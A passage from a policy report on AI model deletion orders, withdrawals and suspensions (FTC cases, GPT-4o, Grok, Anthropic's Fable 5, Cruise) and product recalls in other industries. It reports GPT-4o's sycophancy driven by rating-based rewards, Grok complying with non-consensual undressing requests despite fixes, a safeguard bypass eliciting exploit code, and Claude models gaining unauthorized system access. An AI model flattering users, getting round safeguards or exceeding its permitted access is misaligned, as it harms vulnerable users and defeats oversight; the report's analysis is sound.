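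The FTC might never ask for the deletion of a company's main model, but private plaintiffs have less reason to hold back. The New York Times has asked a court to order the destruction of all OpenAI models that incorporate its articles. A plaintiff with a small claim who can threaten a company's main asset may extract a settlement far larger than the claim is worth. Investors may also decide that useful models are too risky to fund.

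Some supporters of deletion like it because it is a severe threat. Wilf-Townsend agrees that a penalty should sometimes exceed the harm, since many offenders escape detection. If regulators catch one offender in four, a penalty of four times the harm makes the expected penalty about equal to the harm. But the "no bad bytes" rule sets no multiple, so the penalty could be a million times the harm.

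*The Deletion Remedy* therefore proposes that a court work through several questions before ordering deletion:

1. Roughly how much is the model worth, and how much of that value comes from the unlawful data? If the answer is most of it, deletion is probably appropriate.
2. If the share is smaller, how blameworthy was the company? Repeated and knowing violations can justify deletion anyway, while good faith counts against it.
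3. Who would suffer more, the plaintiff if the model survives or the company if it does not? The court should also consider the public, including businesses that rely on the model. Wilf-Townsend compares this to cases about a building that strays over a boundary, where courts usually let it stand if the intrusion is small, removal is expensive and the builder did not know.
4. Would something milder work? A company might filter the model's outputs, train it further or use "machine unlearning", a set of techniques for removing particular information from a trained model. None of these is fully reliable yet.

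Kaminski objects that estimating the data's share of the value brings back the pricing problem that deletion was meant to avoid. Wilf-Townsend answers that a rough estimate is often enough. Cambridge Analytica seems to have built its targeting tools largely from the Facebook data, whereas one novel contributes almost nothing to GPT-4. This answer seems right for the easy cases, but it helps less when a company further trains a general model on a small, specialized set of unlawful data, because most of the commercial value may come from that last step.

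When the hazard is organizational, the question about blame is the most useful of the four because it focuses the court on the company. In a case about Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, the FTC alleged that Amazon repeatedly discovered over several years that it was not deleting location data as customers had asked, and failed each time to fix the problem. Such failures are evidence of what the company tolerated, and they would matter even if the data had added nothing to any model.

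Wilf-Townsend also raises the possibility of a compulsory license, under which a company would pay a fee each time its model produced something too close to a copyrighted work. A court could set the fee above the plaintiff's loss and let the company decide how to reduce such outputs. It would be difficult to decide how close is too close and to count the outputs reliably. But unlike deletion, the fee would make the company pay every time the harm recurred.

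### Unlawful data and harmful use

These questions concern models trained on unlawful data, but a model trained on lawful data can still hurt people. Christina Lee addresses this problem in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, which was still awaiting publication when Frazier and Lee (2026) discussed it in *Scaling Laws* in August. According to Kaminski's review, Lee argues that the FTC has been using two distinct remedies "that happen to share the same mechanics".

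When the FTC orders a company to delete a model because of unlawful data, it takes back what the company gained by wrongdoing, and the order depends on how the company trained the model. Deletion ordered because of harmful use is more like a product recall, which requires a pattern of hazard in normal or foreseeable use but doesn't require that anyone behaved badly. Recalls range from a warning label or a small repair to a halt in production with refunds, and deletion corresponds to the severe end of that range.

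Lee also doubts that deletion affects the right people. One company may train a general model, a second may adapt it and a third may sell it to the business that uses it. Deleting the model may barely affect whoever caused the harm, while hurting other businesses that built on it for unrelated purposes. Lee would still accept deletion when the offense is egregious or the potential harm is great.

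A recall does little, however, when the hazard lies in what a company tells its staff to do with the product.

### Rite Aid

The order that prompted Lee's distinction involved the drugstore chain Rite Aid, which used face recognition in hundreds of stores from October 2012 to July 2020, according to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*. Rite Aid wanted to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other crimes. Most of the stores were in large urban areas, according to the FTC's guidance to businesses. EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid's Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023) reports that Rite Aid used the system disproportionately in neighborhoods where the largest group was not white.

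Two outside companies helped Rite Aid build a database of suspects. It held pictures along with names, birth years and criminal background information, The Record reported. Many of the pictures were poor-quality images from security cameras, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rite Aid Banned From AI Facial Recognition by FTC After Misuse* (2023). When a customer's face seemed to match an entry, the system alerted employees by email or through a phone app.

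Most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify". *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*, by the law firm Manatt, explains that this meant employees should go up to the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. The FTC's complaint (2023) alleges that employees acting on these alerts increased surveillance of people and banned them from entering stores or buying anything.

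Thousands of the matches were wrong. The FTC said the system had, for example, matched customers to people whose original offense took place thousands of miles away, and flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian communities than in mainly white ones. According to EPIC, Rite Aid had neither assessed the system's accuracy nor trained the employees who had to act on the alerts. It also told employees not to reveal the system to customers or the media. Rite Aid said it disagreed with the allegations but was glad to have settled.

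Better software and clearer pictures would have produced fewer false matches, so part of this hazard was technical. But Rite Aid had little reason to find out how bad the software was. Theft cost the company money, while a false accusation mostly harmed the customer, who might not learn that a computer had prompted it. Rite Aid told employees to confront people but didn't train them in when to doubt an alert. A new face-recognition model would not have changed the company's incentives, instructions or lack of training.

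The order required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms derived from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. This probably cost it very little. Rite Aid made its money selling medicines and groceries, and it told Chain Store Age that it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, before the FTC's investigation began. If deletion had been the only requirement, the company could have hired another supplier and given its employees the same instructions.

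It is also unclear how far the instruction to third parties reached. According to an essay in Lawfare, it is doubtful that the FTC could force an uninvolved company to destroy its work, especially abroad, or could be sure that anyone had deleted everything. Tracing every product that has benefited from a set of data may be impossible if nobody kept records.

The order's other terms governed Rite Aid's conduct. The company could not use face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. If it later wanted to use such systems for certain purposes, it would have to set up a program to monitor the risks, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. This requirement applied whichever model Rite Aid chose. According to Retail TouchPoints' *FTC Imposes 5-Year Ban on Rite Aid's 'Reckless' Use*, the company also had to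 tell people when it added them to a database for such a system, post clear notices and let outside assessors check its data security.

Telling people that they are on a list lets them dispute it and would have ended the secrecy that protected the old system, but it still leaves much of the work to the customer. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Framework for Remedy* (2025), a guide to court remedies against digital platforms, warns that few users have taken up the protective tools platforms offer. The monitoring program and the ban look stronger because they do not depend on customers noticing anything.

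But terms like these work only if the company obeys them, and the FTC said Rite Aid had already broken promises it made in an earlier settlement with the agency.

### What became of the companies

The FTC's targets provide limited evidence about deterrence. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in 2018, so the 2019 order to delete its models applied to a company that no longer had a business to change. When Rite Aid settled, it was already in bankruptcy, partly because of claims over opioid prescriptions (Meyer, 2023, *Rite Aid 'left its customers facing humiliation,' says FTC*). It closed its last stores in October 2025, less than halfway through its five-year ban on using face recognition, so it never had to show whether it could use the technology responsibly.

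Everalbum, which later became Paravision, was a better test because face recognition was part of what it sold. It used its customers' photos to train a tool for its own app and for business clients, and it had also trained on public collections of faces. The FTC required the company to delete the models built with customers' photos, but that requirement alone did not stop it from training another model on photos it had a right to use. Wilf-Townsend thinks much of the commercial value came from the private photos. If so, Everalbum lost something it could not easily replace, and deletion had the effect its supporters want. A company with a ready supply of lawful photos would have lost much less.

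Large technology companies have mostly kept their models. The 2023 Alexa settlement only stopped Amazon from training on recordings after it was supposed to have deleted them. Wilf-Townsend points out that it did not make Amazon delete any existing model, though some commentators have discussed it as a case of model deletion. Ring, which Amazon owns, did have to delete models, but only those built from its review of customers' videos. None of the ten orders required a developer to destroy a leading general-purpose model.

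Ten orders in a little over five years is about two a year for the whole economy, so the yearly chance for any one company is tiny unless it has already attracted the FTC's attention. In the worked example, a company facing a $300 million rebuild would become careful only if the yearly risk of deletion were close to 10 percent, and nothing in the FTC's record suggests a risk that high.

### When retraining is cheap

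The threat of deletion is also weaker when a company can rebuild quickly. Suppose the hypothetical company could retrain its model in two weeks for $3 million, instead of in six months for $30 million. It nets $85 million a year while the product is running. The following table shows how much one deletion costs the company and how likely deletion must be for it to obey each of two rules. The first rule requires it to license its training data for a single payment of $20 million. The second requires the $40 million precaution, which leaves it $28 million a year worse off.

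| | Slow rebuild | Quick rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | $30 million | $3 million |
| Earnings lost while rebuilding | $42.5 million | $3.3 million |
| Cost of one deletion | $72.5 million | $6.3 million |
| Chance of deletion that makes licensing the data worthwhile | 22 percent | 76 percent |
| Yearly chance that makes the precaution worthwhile | 39 percent | Impossible |

For the data, the company compares the $20 million it saves by not paying with what happens if the regulator catches it, when it must buy the license after all and also bear the cost of deletion. If *p* is the chance of that, and *D* is the cost of a deletion, breaking the law pays as long as

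20 > *p*(20 + *D*).

When a quick rebuild cuts the company's loss from a deletion, *D*, from $72.5 million to $6.3 million, the company can run a much higher risk of being caught and still come out ahead. Deterring it from skipping the precaution is harder, because skipping it saves $28 million a year. With the quick rebuild, a regulator would have to delete the model more than four times a year to make skipping the precaution unprofitable.

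A company that only needs to match its old model may be able to do so for less than it spent the first time. Wilf-Townsend cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but a report of only "a few tens of millions of dollars" for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025. A company that needs to stay at the front, however, faces the rising costs that Bengio and colleagues describe.

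Deletion also leaves a company with most of what it learned. Its engineers still know which methods worked, and its other models can help train the replacement, for instance by generating artificial training images. The FTC's broad wording might cover a replacement trained on a deleted model's output, but someone would have to trace the connection. However, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals told CyberScoop that engineers do not design AI systems to be rolled back, so removing one set of data may mean retraining. A company that has mixed unlawful data into many products could face a large bill even if each model is cheap.

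The prospect of losing one of the most expensive models would frighten any developer, but the size of that loss also makes judges and regulators reluctant to order deletion. Thousands of other businesses may depend on the model, and their losses count against deletion under the questions Wilf-Townsend proposes. The developer can therefore reasonably expect a court to consider milder remedies first, such as filters or damages. Like an off-switch, a deletion order would also not reach copies of the weights that the developer had already published.

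## What happened when AI companies withdrew a model?

Companies have stopped or restricted AI systems while keeping the underlying technology, sometimes by choice and sometimes under orders. Four cases are documented well enough to show what each company did next. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that flattered users and encouraged some users' delusions. Elon Musk's xAI patched its chatbot Grok after three scandals. Anthropic suspended two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after a US government order. California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

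| | GPT-4o | Grok | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What went | One update, and later the whole model | Some posts and functions | Both models | Permits for driverless cars |
| For how long | A few days in August 2025, then for good from February 2026 | The chatbot kept running | 18 days under controls | From October 2023 until GM gave up on robotaxis in December 2024 |
| What replaced it | An earlier version, then newer models | The same chatbot, patched | The same models with a new filter | GM's driver-assistance systems, and other firms' robotaxis |
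| Change in the company | Promised that bad behavior could block a launch | Little visible change | Promised the government earlier access | New leaders, then closure |
| Who bore the cost | Users attached to the model | People in the images it altered | Customers | Staff and GM |

### GPT-4o and its users' ratings

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) in check.

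A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer gets 8 points from the main signal and 4 from users, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If user ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer's combined score is 8 − 4*w* and the flattering one's is 6 + 3*w*. Training favors the flattering answer once *w* is above 2/7 (about 29 percent), even though the honest answer still scores higher on the main signal.

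Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the new version's behavior "felt" slightly off. Its automated test results looked good, but the tests OpenAI used to approve launches did not measure sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns, "due to the positive signals from the users", and later said this was the wrong decision.

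The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* summarizes press reports that make the decision look more deliberate. According to the New York Times, OpenAI judged ChatGPT's success by how many users returned each day and week. An internal team warned that a planned update was sycophantic, but managers overrode the warning. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the warning came from a different team. In either account, OpenAI gave more weight to evidence that users liked the model than to staff doubts, and a company that measures success by return visits is likely to make the same choice about its next model.

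The update was fully live for about three days before OpenAI began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o on April 28. That removed the newest flaw, but The Decoder reports that the earlier version was still sycophantic. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, and to block a launch over bad behavior even when user trials look good. The second promise matters more here because it would change how the company makes decisions, but outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI kept it. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists, noted that the company had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification.

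### Removing the whole model

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded at the time that consumer accounts lost the older model without notice. Users protested, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised to restore it for subscribers. By the following week it was a default option for everyone on a paid plan, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Those plans started at $20 a month, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to restore the model, even though reports of psychotic episodes among users were already public.

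The lasting withdrawal of GPT-4o came on February 13, 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had also said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. The withdrawal was incomplete. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the model would stay available through the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products.

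By then nearly all of OpenAI's users had stopped using GPT-4o, so the company lost little by withdrawing it. The withdrawal was harder on the remaining users, who may have numbered in the hundreds of thousands. Some thought of GPT-4o as a friend or therapist, and one man told the Journal that it had talked him out of suicide. But keeping the model available had harmed other people. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o, and families were suing OpenAI over suicides and breakdowns.

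OpenAI's commercial interests would explain the timing of the withdrawal about as well as safety concerns would. The company gave way when paying customers objected, and retired the model once most of them had accepted a replacement. The withdrawal may still have protected the remaining users, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI had become more willing to give up a popular product because it was harmful.

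### Did the successors flatter less?

The later models did improve. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took real conversations from 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They had each model write the next reply to 589 conversation histories, and another model judged whether each reply showed any of 16 worrying or protective behaviors.

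| Share of replies | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional, such as endorsing a false belief | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Sycophantic | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Relational, such as expressing romantic affinity | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 6.7% | under 1% |

These rates are much higher than in ordinary use because Moore and colleagues picked conversations that had gone wrong. The comparison between models is more informative, although the judge was itself an OpenAI model and agreed with human raters only about 78 percent of the time. Each extra 100 messages of earlier conversation raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points.

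The improvement was uneven across models. GPT-4 Turbo, which came before GPT-4o, gave delusional replies 32.3 percent of the time and was about as sycophantic as GPT-5.4. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI launched in the same month as the bad update, gave delusional replies about as often as GPT-4o. The tendency appeared in more than one product, as we would expect if it came from how the company trained and chose its models, though shared training data could also explain it. Rolling back one update could not have fixed either cause.

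More recent models still flatter users who press them. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user press each model over several exchanges, for instance by insisting without new evidence that a colleague had missed a deadline on purpose. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave way or flattered the user in 27.4 percent of the scenarios, one of the better results. Five of the eight models failed in roughly half or more, and the worst, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, failed in 64.4 percent. The test did not include GPT-4o, so it cannot show how much OpenAI's models have improved since then.

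Pulipaka and colleagues also showed that a company could reduce the problem fairly easily. An instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failures to 3.1 percent, but it made the model colder toward people who had shared something painful. A longer instruction asking for both honesty and warmth cut the failures to 8.2 percent without making the model colder. They had tuned that instruction on their own test, so it might work less well elsewhere. Still, some of the remaining flattery seems to be a choice about how the product should feel.

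A user who loses one agreeable model can also find another, including models from other developers that OpenAI cannot withdraw. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), 73 to 81 percent of open-source models' validating replies to delusional users were unsafe, compared with under 5 percent for two proprietary models.

It is hard to say how much the withdrawals contributed to the better scores. OpenAI may have learned from the April failure and trained later models differently, as it promised. But it also had better training methods by 2026 and faced lawsuits, press coverage and a demand from 42 US states that AI companies guard against sycophantic and delusional outputs. OpenAI says better successors made the final withdrawal possible, so that withdrawal cannot have produced them.

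### Three fixes to Grok

xAI dealt with its problems differently. It left Grok running and changed whatever had caused the latest outcry.

| When | What Grok did | xAI's explanation | The fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Someone made an "unauthorized modification" to its instructions | Updated the chatbot |
| July 2025 | Praised Hitler and made antisemitic comments | Musk said it was "too compliant to user prompts" | Deleted posts and added a block on hate speech |
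| January 2026 | Undressed real people in images without their consent | An "isolated" lapse in safeguards | Limited image editing, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing |

In the first incident, someone changed Grok's prompt, the standing instructions it receives before it answers. The change went live at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, according to xAI's statement in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1072*, and the company later blamed a rogue employee. If that is right, the model worked as usual and the weakness was in the company, which let one person alter a public product without effective review. Correcting the prompt would stop the posts, but only changing who can edit the prompt and who checks the edits would make a repeat less likely.

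The antisemitic posts came less than two months later, and four days after Musk announced that xAI had "improved" Grok significantly, as CBS News reported. Musk said the chatbot had been too eager to please. That describes the model's behavior but doesn't explain why xAI released a version that users could manipulate so easily. The fix this time was to filter hate speech before Grok posts it. This was broader than the fix in May because it would catch some later failures whatever their cause.

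Grok's sexualized images did more direct harm. At the peak in January 2026, people used Grok thousands of times an hour to digitally undress others in images it posted in public replies on X, Musk's social network, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). xAI had at first called the problem isolated, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). On January 14, xAI said it had blocked all X users from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

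Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters tested the new limits. They uploaded photographs of themselves and one another in clothes, told Grok that the people in them had not consented, and asked for sexualized versions. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between January 14 and 16, including 17 in which a reporter had said the pictures would be used to degrade the person. In a second round on January 27 and 28, it complied with 29 of 43.

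The first round began on the day of the announcement, when xAI might still have been making the change, so the second is the better test of the fix. The fall from 82 to 67 percent could be chance in samples this small. The fix did stop Grok's public account on X from producing the same flood of images, but the separate Grok chatbot still made them on request. The change therefore helped people whose altered pictures would have appeared publicly on X, but did little for anyone whose picture a user altered in private.

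The reporters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. Their makers compete with xAI for users and have image tools or models of their own, so neither market pressure nor the state of the technology forced xAI to allow this, which points to the company's own choices. An automatically written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls*, relays complaints from former employees that xAI weakened its safety measures, reportedly with Musk's encouragement.

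More charitably, the three incidents may be separate mistakes by a young company in a hurry, since they involved different kinds of harm and, on xAI's account, different causes. Grok also answers people in public, so its failures are easier to notice than those of a chatbot used privately. And xAI does seem able to change the model's character. Grok 4.6 had the lowest sycophancy rate of the eight models in the test by Pulipaka and colleagues, at 26.2 percent, although it was also by far the coldest. The earlier Grok 4.20 had been among the worst models in the study by Moore and colleagues, but the two tests differ too much to show how much the model improved.

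### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organizations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

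Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the findings minor and objects that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, administration officials said Anthropic had failed to take the concern seriously. The dispute is difficult to settle because the government did not publish its order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export-control law as the likely basis for the order and calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

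The government relaxed the controls on Mythos 5 for approved American organizations on June 26 and lifted those on Fable 5 on June 30. In between, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in more than 99 percent of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found, and that blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards before the models came back.

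The direct gain in safety was probably small. Anthropic tried the exploit demonstration on eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce it. Anthropic also says that the government's testers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Meanwhile, the classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which adds to the burden on people who use such models to find and repair flaws. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that some of them were already complaining about Fable 5's restrictions.

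The suspension was stronger as leverage, because an open-ended stop can win changes that the threat of a short one cannot. A closure fixed in advance at 18 days would cost the hypothetical company in the worked example about $4 million, far too little to deter it. But Anthropic did not know when the order would end, and a company in that position earns nothing from the product until it satisfies the government. If the hypothetical company believed that the government would hold out, it would accept the $40 million precaution at once, because a net gain of $57 million a year is better than none.

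The government has to be able to tell when the company has complied. Checking this was fairly easy with Fable 5 because testers could run the reported technique against the new classifier and count how often it got through. They could not have checked in two weeks whether managers had started listening to warnings from staff, because that might not become clear until a deadline or a commercial crisis.

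Beyond the classifier, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, share information about serious attempts to bypass those safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments could also affect later releases, but they are voluntary and build on nearly two years of cooperation with the government.

Anthropic had other reasons to cooperate. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which an open quarrel with the administration could have disrupted. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Some observers suspected that the government had singled the company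 out. If they are right, the episode may show more about political pressure than about how a safety regulator would use a suspension.

The fix also dealt only with people tricking Fable 5 into helping them, and would not necessarily stop a model from doing damage while carrying out its own task. On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

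### Cruise

The suspension that affected a company most deeply involved a robotaxi. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, misclassified the impact as a side collision and pulled over as designed, dragging her about 20 feet.

That was a technical failure, and Cruise soon changed the software and recalled its cars. But the California Department of Motor Vehicles also objected to how Cruise had reported the crash, a problem that better software could not fix. When the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, it said the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

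Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. Cruise published the findings. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3. In those meetings, Cruise played, or tried to play, a video of the whole event and assumed that officials would ask about it. Internet problems probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Executives were preoccupied with telling the press that the human driver had caused the accident. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

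Its report also describes a meeting the day after the crash at which the safety and engineering teams asked whether to take the fleet off the road. The chief executive and the chief operating officer said no. Three weeks later the state ordered the fleet off the road in California, and Cruise then paused its operations across the country.

Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise had meant to mislead officials in its briefings. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false written report, which left out the dragging, to influence a federal investigation (US Department of Justice, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It agreed to pay $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which let it avoid trial as long as it kept to the terms (Claims Journal, 2024). California's utilities regulator fined it another $112,500 (Transport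 Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*).

Neither fine would have mattered much to a company that had lost more than $10 billion since 2016, but without the permits Cruise could not carry passengers in driverless cars in its home state. Its chief executive, chief product officer and head of communications left, and nine more people followed in December 2023, including leaders from its legal, government affairs and safety teams. Cruise created the post of chief safety officer, and GM sent in experienced managers to repair Cruise's dealings with regulators. These changes affected the people and habits behind the failure to disclose. But the company also laid off 24 percent of its workforce, according to CBT News, which hurt staff who had no part in that failure.

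GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so Cruise's new leaders never had the chance to show whether they would run a large driverless service more openly. The suspension may have hastened that decision, but GM might well have given up on robotaxis even without the crash, because the business was in trouble for other reasons. GM (2024) cited the time and money it would take to expand. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* puts Cruise's revenue since 2016 at under $500 million, less than a twentieth of its operating losses. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* notes that Waymo, a rival owned by Google's parent company, was meanwhile expanding into more cities.

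Cruise's way of running robotaxis ended, but the technology survived. GM moved Cruise's engineers to work on driver assistance for ordinary cars, and Waymo continued to operate robotaxis.

### Why four cases cannot give a rate

Removal changed the company in one of the four cases if only Cruise counts as a success, and in two if Anthropic's commitments also count. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often withdrawals work. Even if the four cases had been picked at random, one success would be compatible with a true rate from under 1 percent to about 81 percent (95 percent confidence interval).

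These cases are well documented because each caused a scandal or a fight with a government, so they are far from a random sample. Companies also retire models routinely. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, and GPT-5.1 less than four weeks later, apparently for reasons unrelated to harm. Other successes may leave no public trace, such as when a company pulls a dangerous model before outsiders notice or cancels a release because it fears an order.

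The cases also lack good comparisons. To learn how the suspension affected Cruise, one would want to compare it with a similar company that had a similar crash, told regulators as little about it, and kept its permits.

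## Do companies in other industries change after a recall or a forced closure?

Other industries have a much longer record of recalls and closures than AI does. Carmakers in the United States have recalled vehicles often enough since the 1960s for researchers to follow many companies over decades and compare what happened after their recalls.

### Recalls of cars and toys

*The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004) examines whether a company learns more from a recall it starts itself or from one that a regulator forces on it. Managers who choose to act may be more committed to finding out what went wrong, while managers under orders may become defensive and do the minimum. But a complacent company may need an outside order before it changes.

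Haunschild and Rhee used every recall between 1966 and 1999 by companies selling passenger cars in the United States to estimate how a company's past voluntary and involuntary recalls affected its later recall rate. Companies learned more from voluntary recalls than from involuntary ones, as measured by the reduction in later involuntary recalls. Haunschild and Rhee attribute at least part of this difference to shallower learning after involuntary recalls.

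Learning in this sense may not make cars safer. A company that has become quicker to recall cars voluntarily will have fewer involuntary recalls even if its cars have as many defects as before. The companies that recalled cars voluntarily may also have been better run to begin with. Outside pressure can also influence voluntary recalls. According to *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (2022), news coverage influences managers' decisions about them when the defect is serious.

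In *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert looked at safety more directly. They followed 27 makes of car, accounting for about 95 percent of US passenger-car sales, from 1995 to 2011. For each make and year, they divided the number of cars recalled by the number sold the year before. They then looked at the reliability of the make's new cars one year later, and at its recalls and injuries from vehicle faults the year after that. They compared year-to-year changes, which removes the effect of lasting differences between makes.

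When a car brand recalled more cars, buyers of its new cars reported fewer problems the following year. Their reports covered all of the brand's new models, including those it had not recalled, so the companies seem to have learned more than how to repair one defect. Injuries and further recalls then also fell.

The effect on injuries was small, however. An increase in recalls equal to a year's sales was associated with roughly 1 to 1.6 fewer injuries per million cars sold, compared with an average of about 70. Kalaignanam and colleagues report reductions of about 4 to 7 injuries, but for an increase in recalls equal to four years' sales.

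Car makes with a poor reputation for quality improved the most after a recall. For makes that consumers rated highly, the effect on reliability was too small to distinguish from chance, perhaps because a good reputation protects a company from blame and so weakens its motive to improve. Companies that shared parts, designs and factories across their models also improved more, presumably because they could apply lessons from one model to the others.

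Kalaignanam and colleagues did not separate voluntary recalls from mandated ones, so their results cannot answer Haunschild and Rhee's question. In *Is recalling good?*, Bapuji, Crossan and Hora studied 192 companies that recalled toys in the United States between 1997 and 2007, and found that experience with recalls was associated with fewer later recalls. Research on toys cannot answer the question either, because US consumer-product recalls all count as voluntary, even when the safety agency starts the discussion.

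Mattel's response to its 2007 recall of toys with too much lead in the paint is an example of deeper learning. Before the recall, Mattel asked its suppliers to test their paint and certify that it was safe. Afterward, it began testing each batch itself at three stages of production, which protects children from lead in future toys as well as the recalled ones.

If AI companies behave like carmakers, a developer would learn less from a government order, such as the one against Fable 5, than from a voluntary withdrawal. But the comparison is weak, partly because carmakers have had decades of recalls to learn from, while an AI company may face only one forced withdrawal. A car recall also usually repairs a known defect and leaves the car on sale, whereas withdrawing an AI model removes the whole product. Finally, researchers can count car recalls in a public database that goes back to 1966,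 and no similar database exists for AI.

AI companies may find it easier than carmakers to apply a lesson across their products, because they often build many of them on one underlying model. But these studies are about defects, so they have little bearing on a company that profits from a product working as planned. They also do not separate recalls that required a repair from those in which a regulator demanded changes in the company, so individual cases are a better guide to that difference.

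### Boeing

Regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two fatal crashes, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let it carry passengers again in November 2020. Before flying it again, airlines had to install revised flight-control software and give their pilots new training. These conditions addressed the fault behind the crashes but had much less to do with how Boeing ran its factories.

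On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. The aircraft was at about 16,000 feet with 177 people on board, and eight suffered minor injuries, according to CBS News. During a repair at the factory, workers had removed the four bolts holding the panel in place and never put them back, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Any one of the bolts could have prevented the blowout, according to Michigan Public (2025), and investigators never found out who had closed the panel without them.

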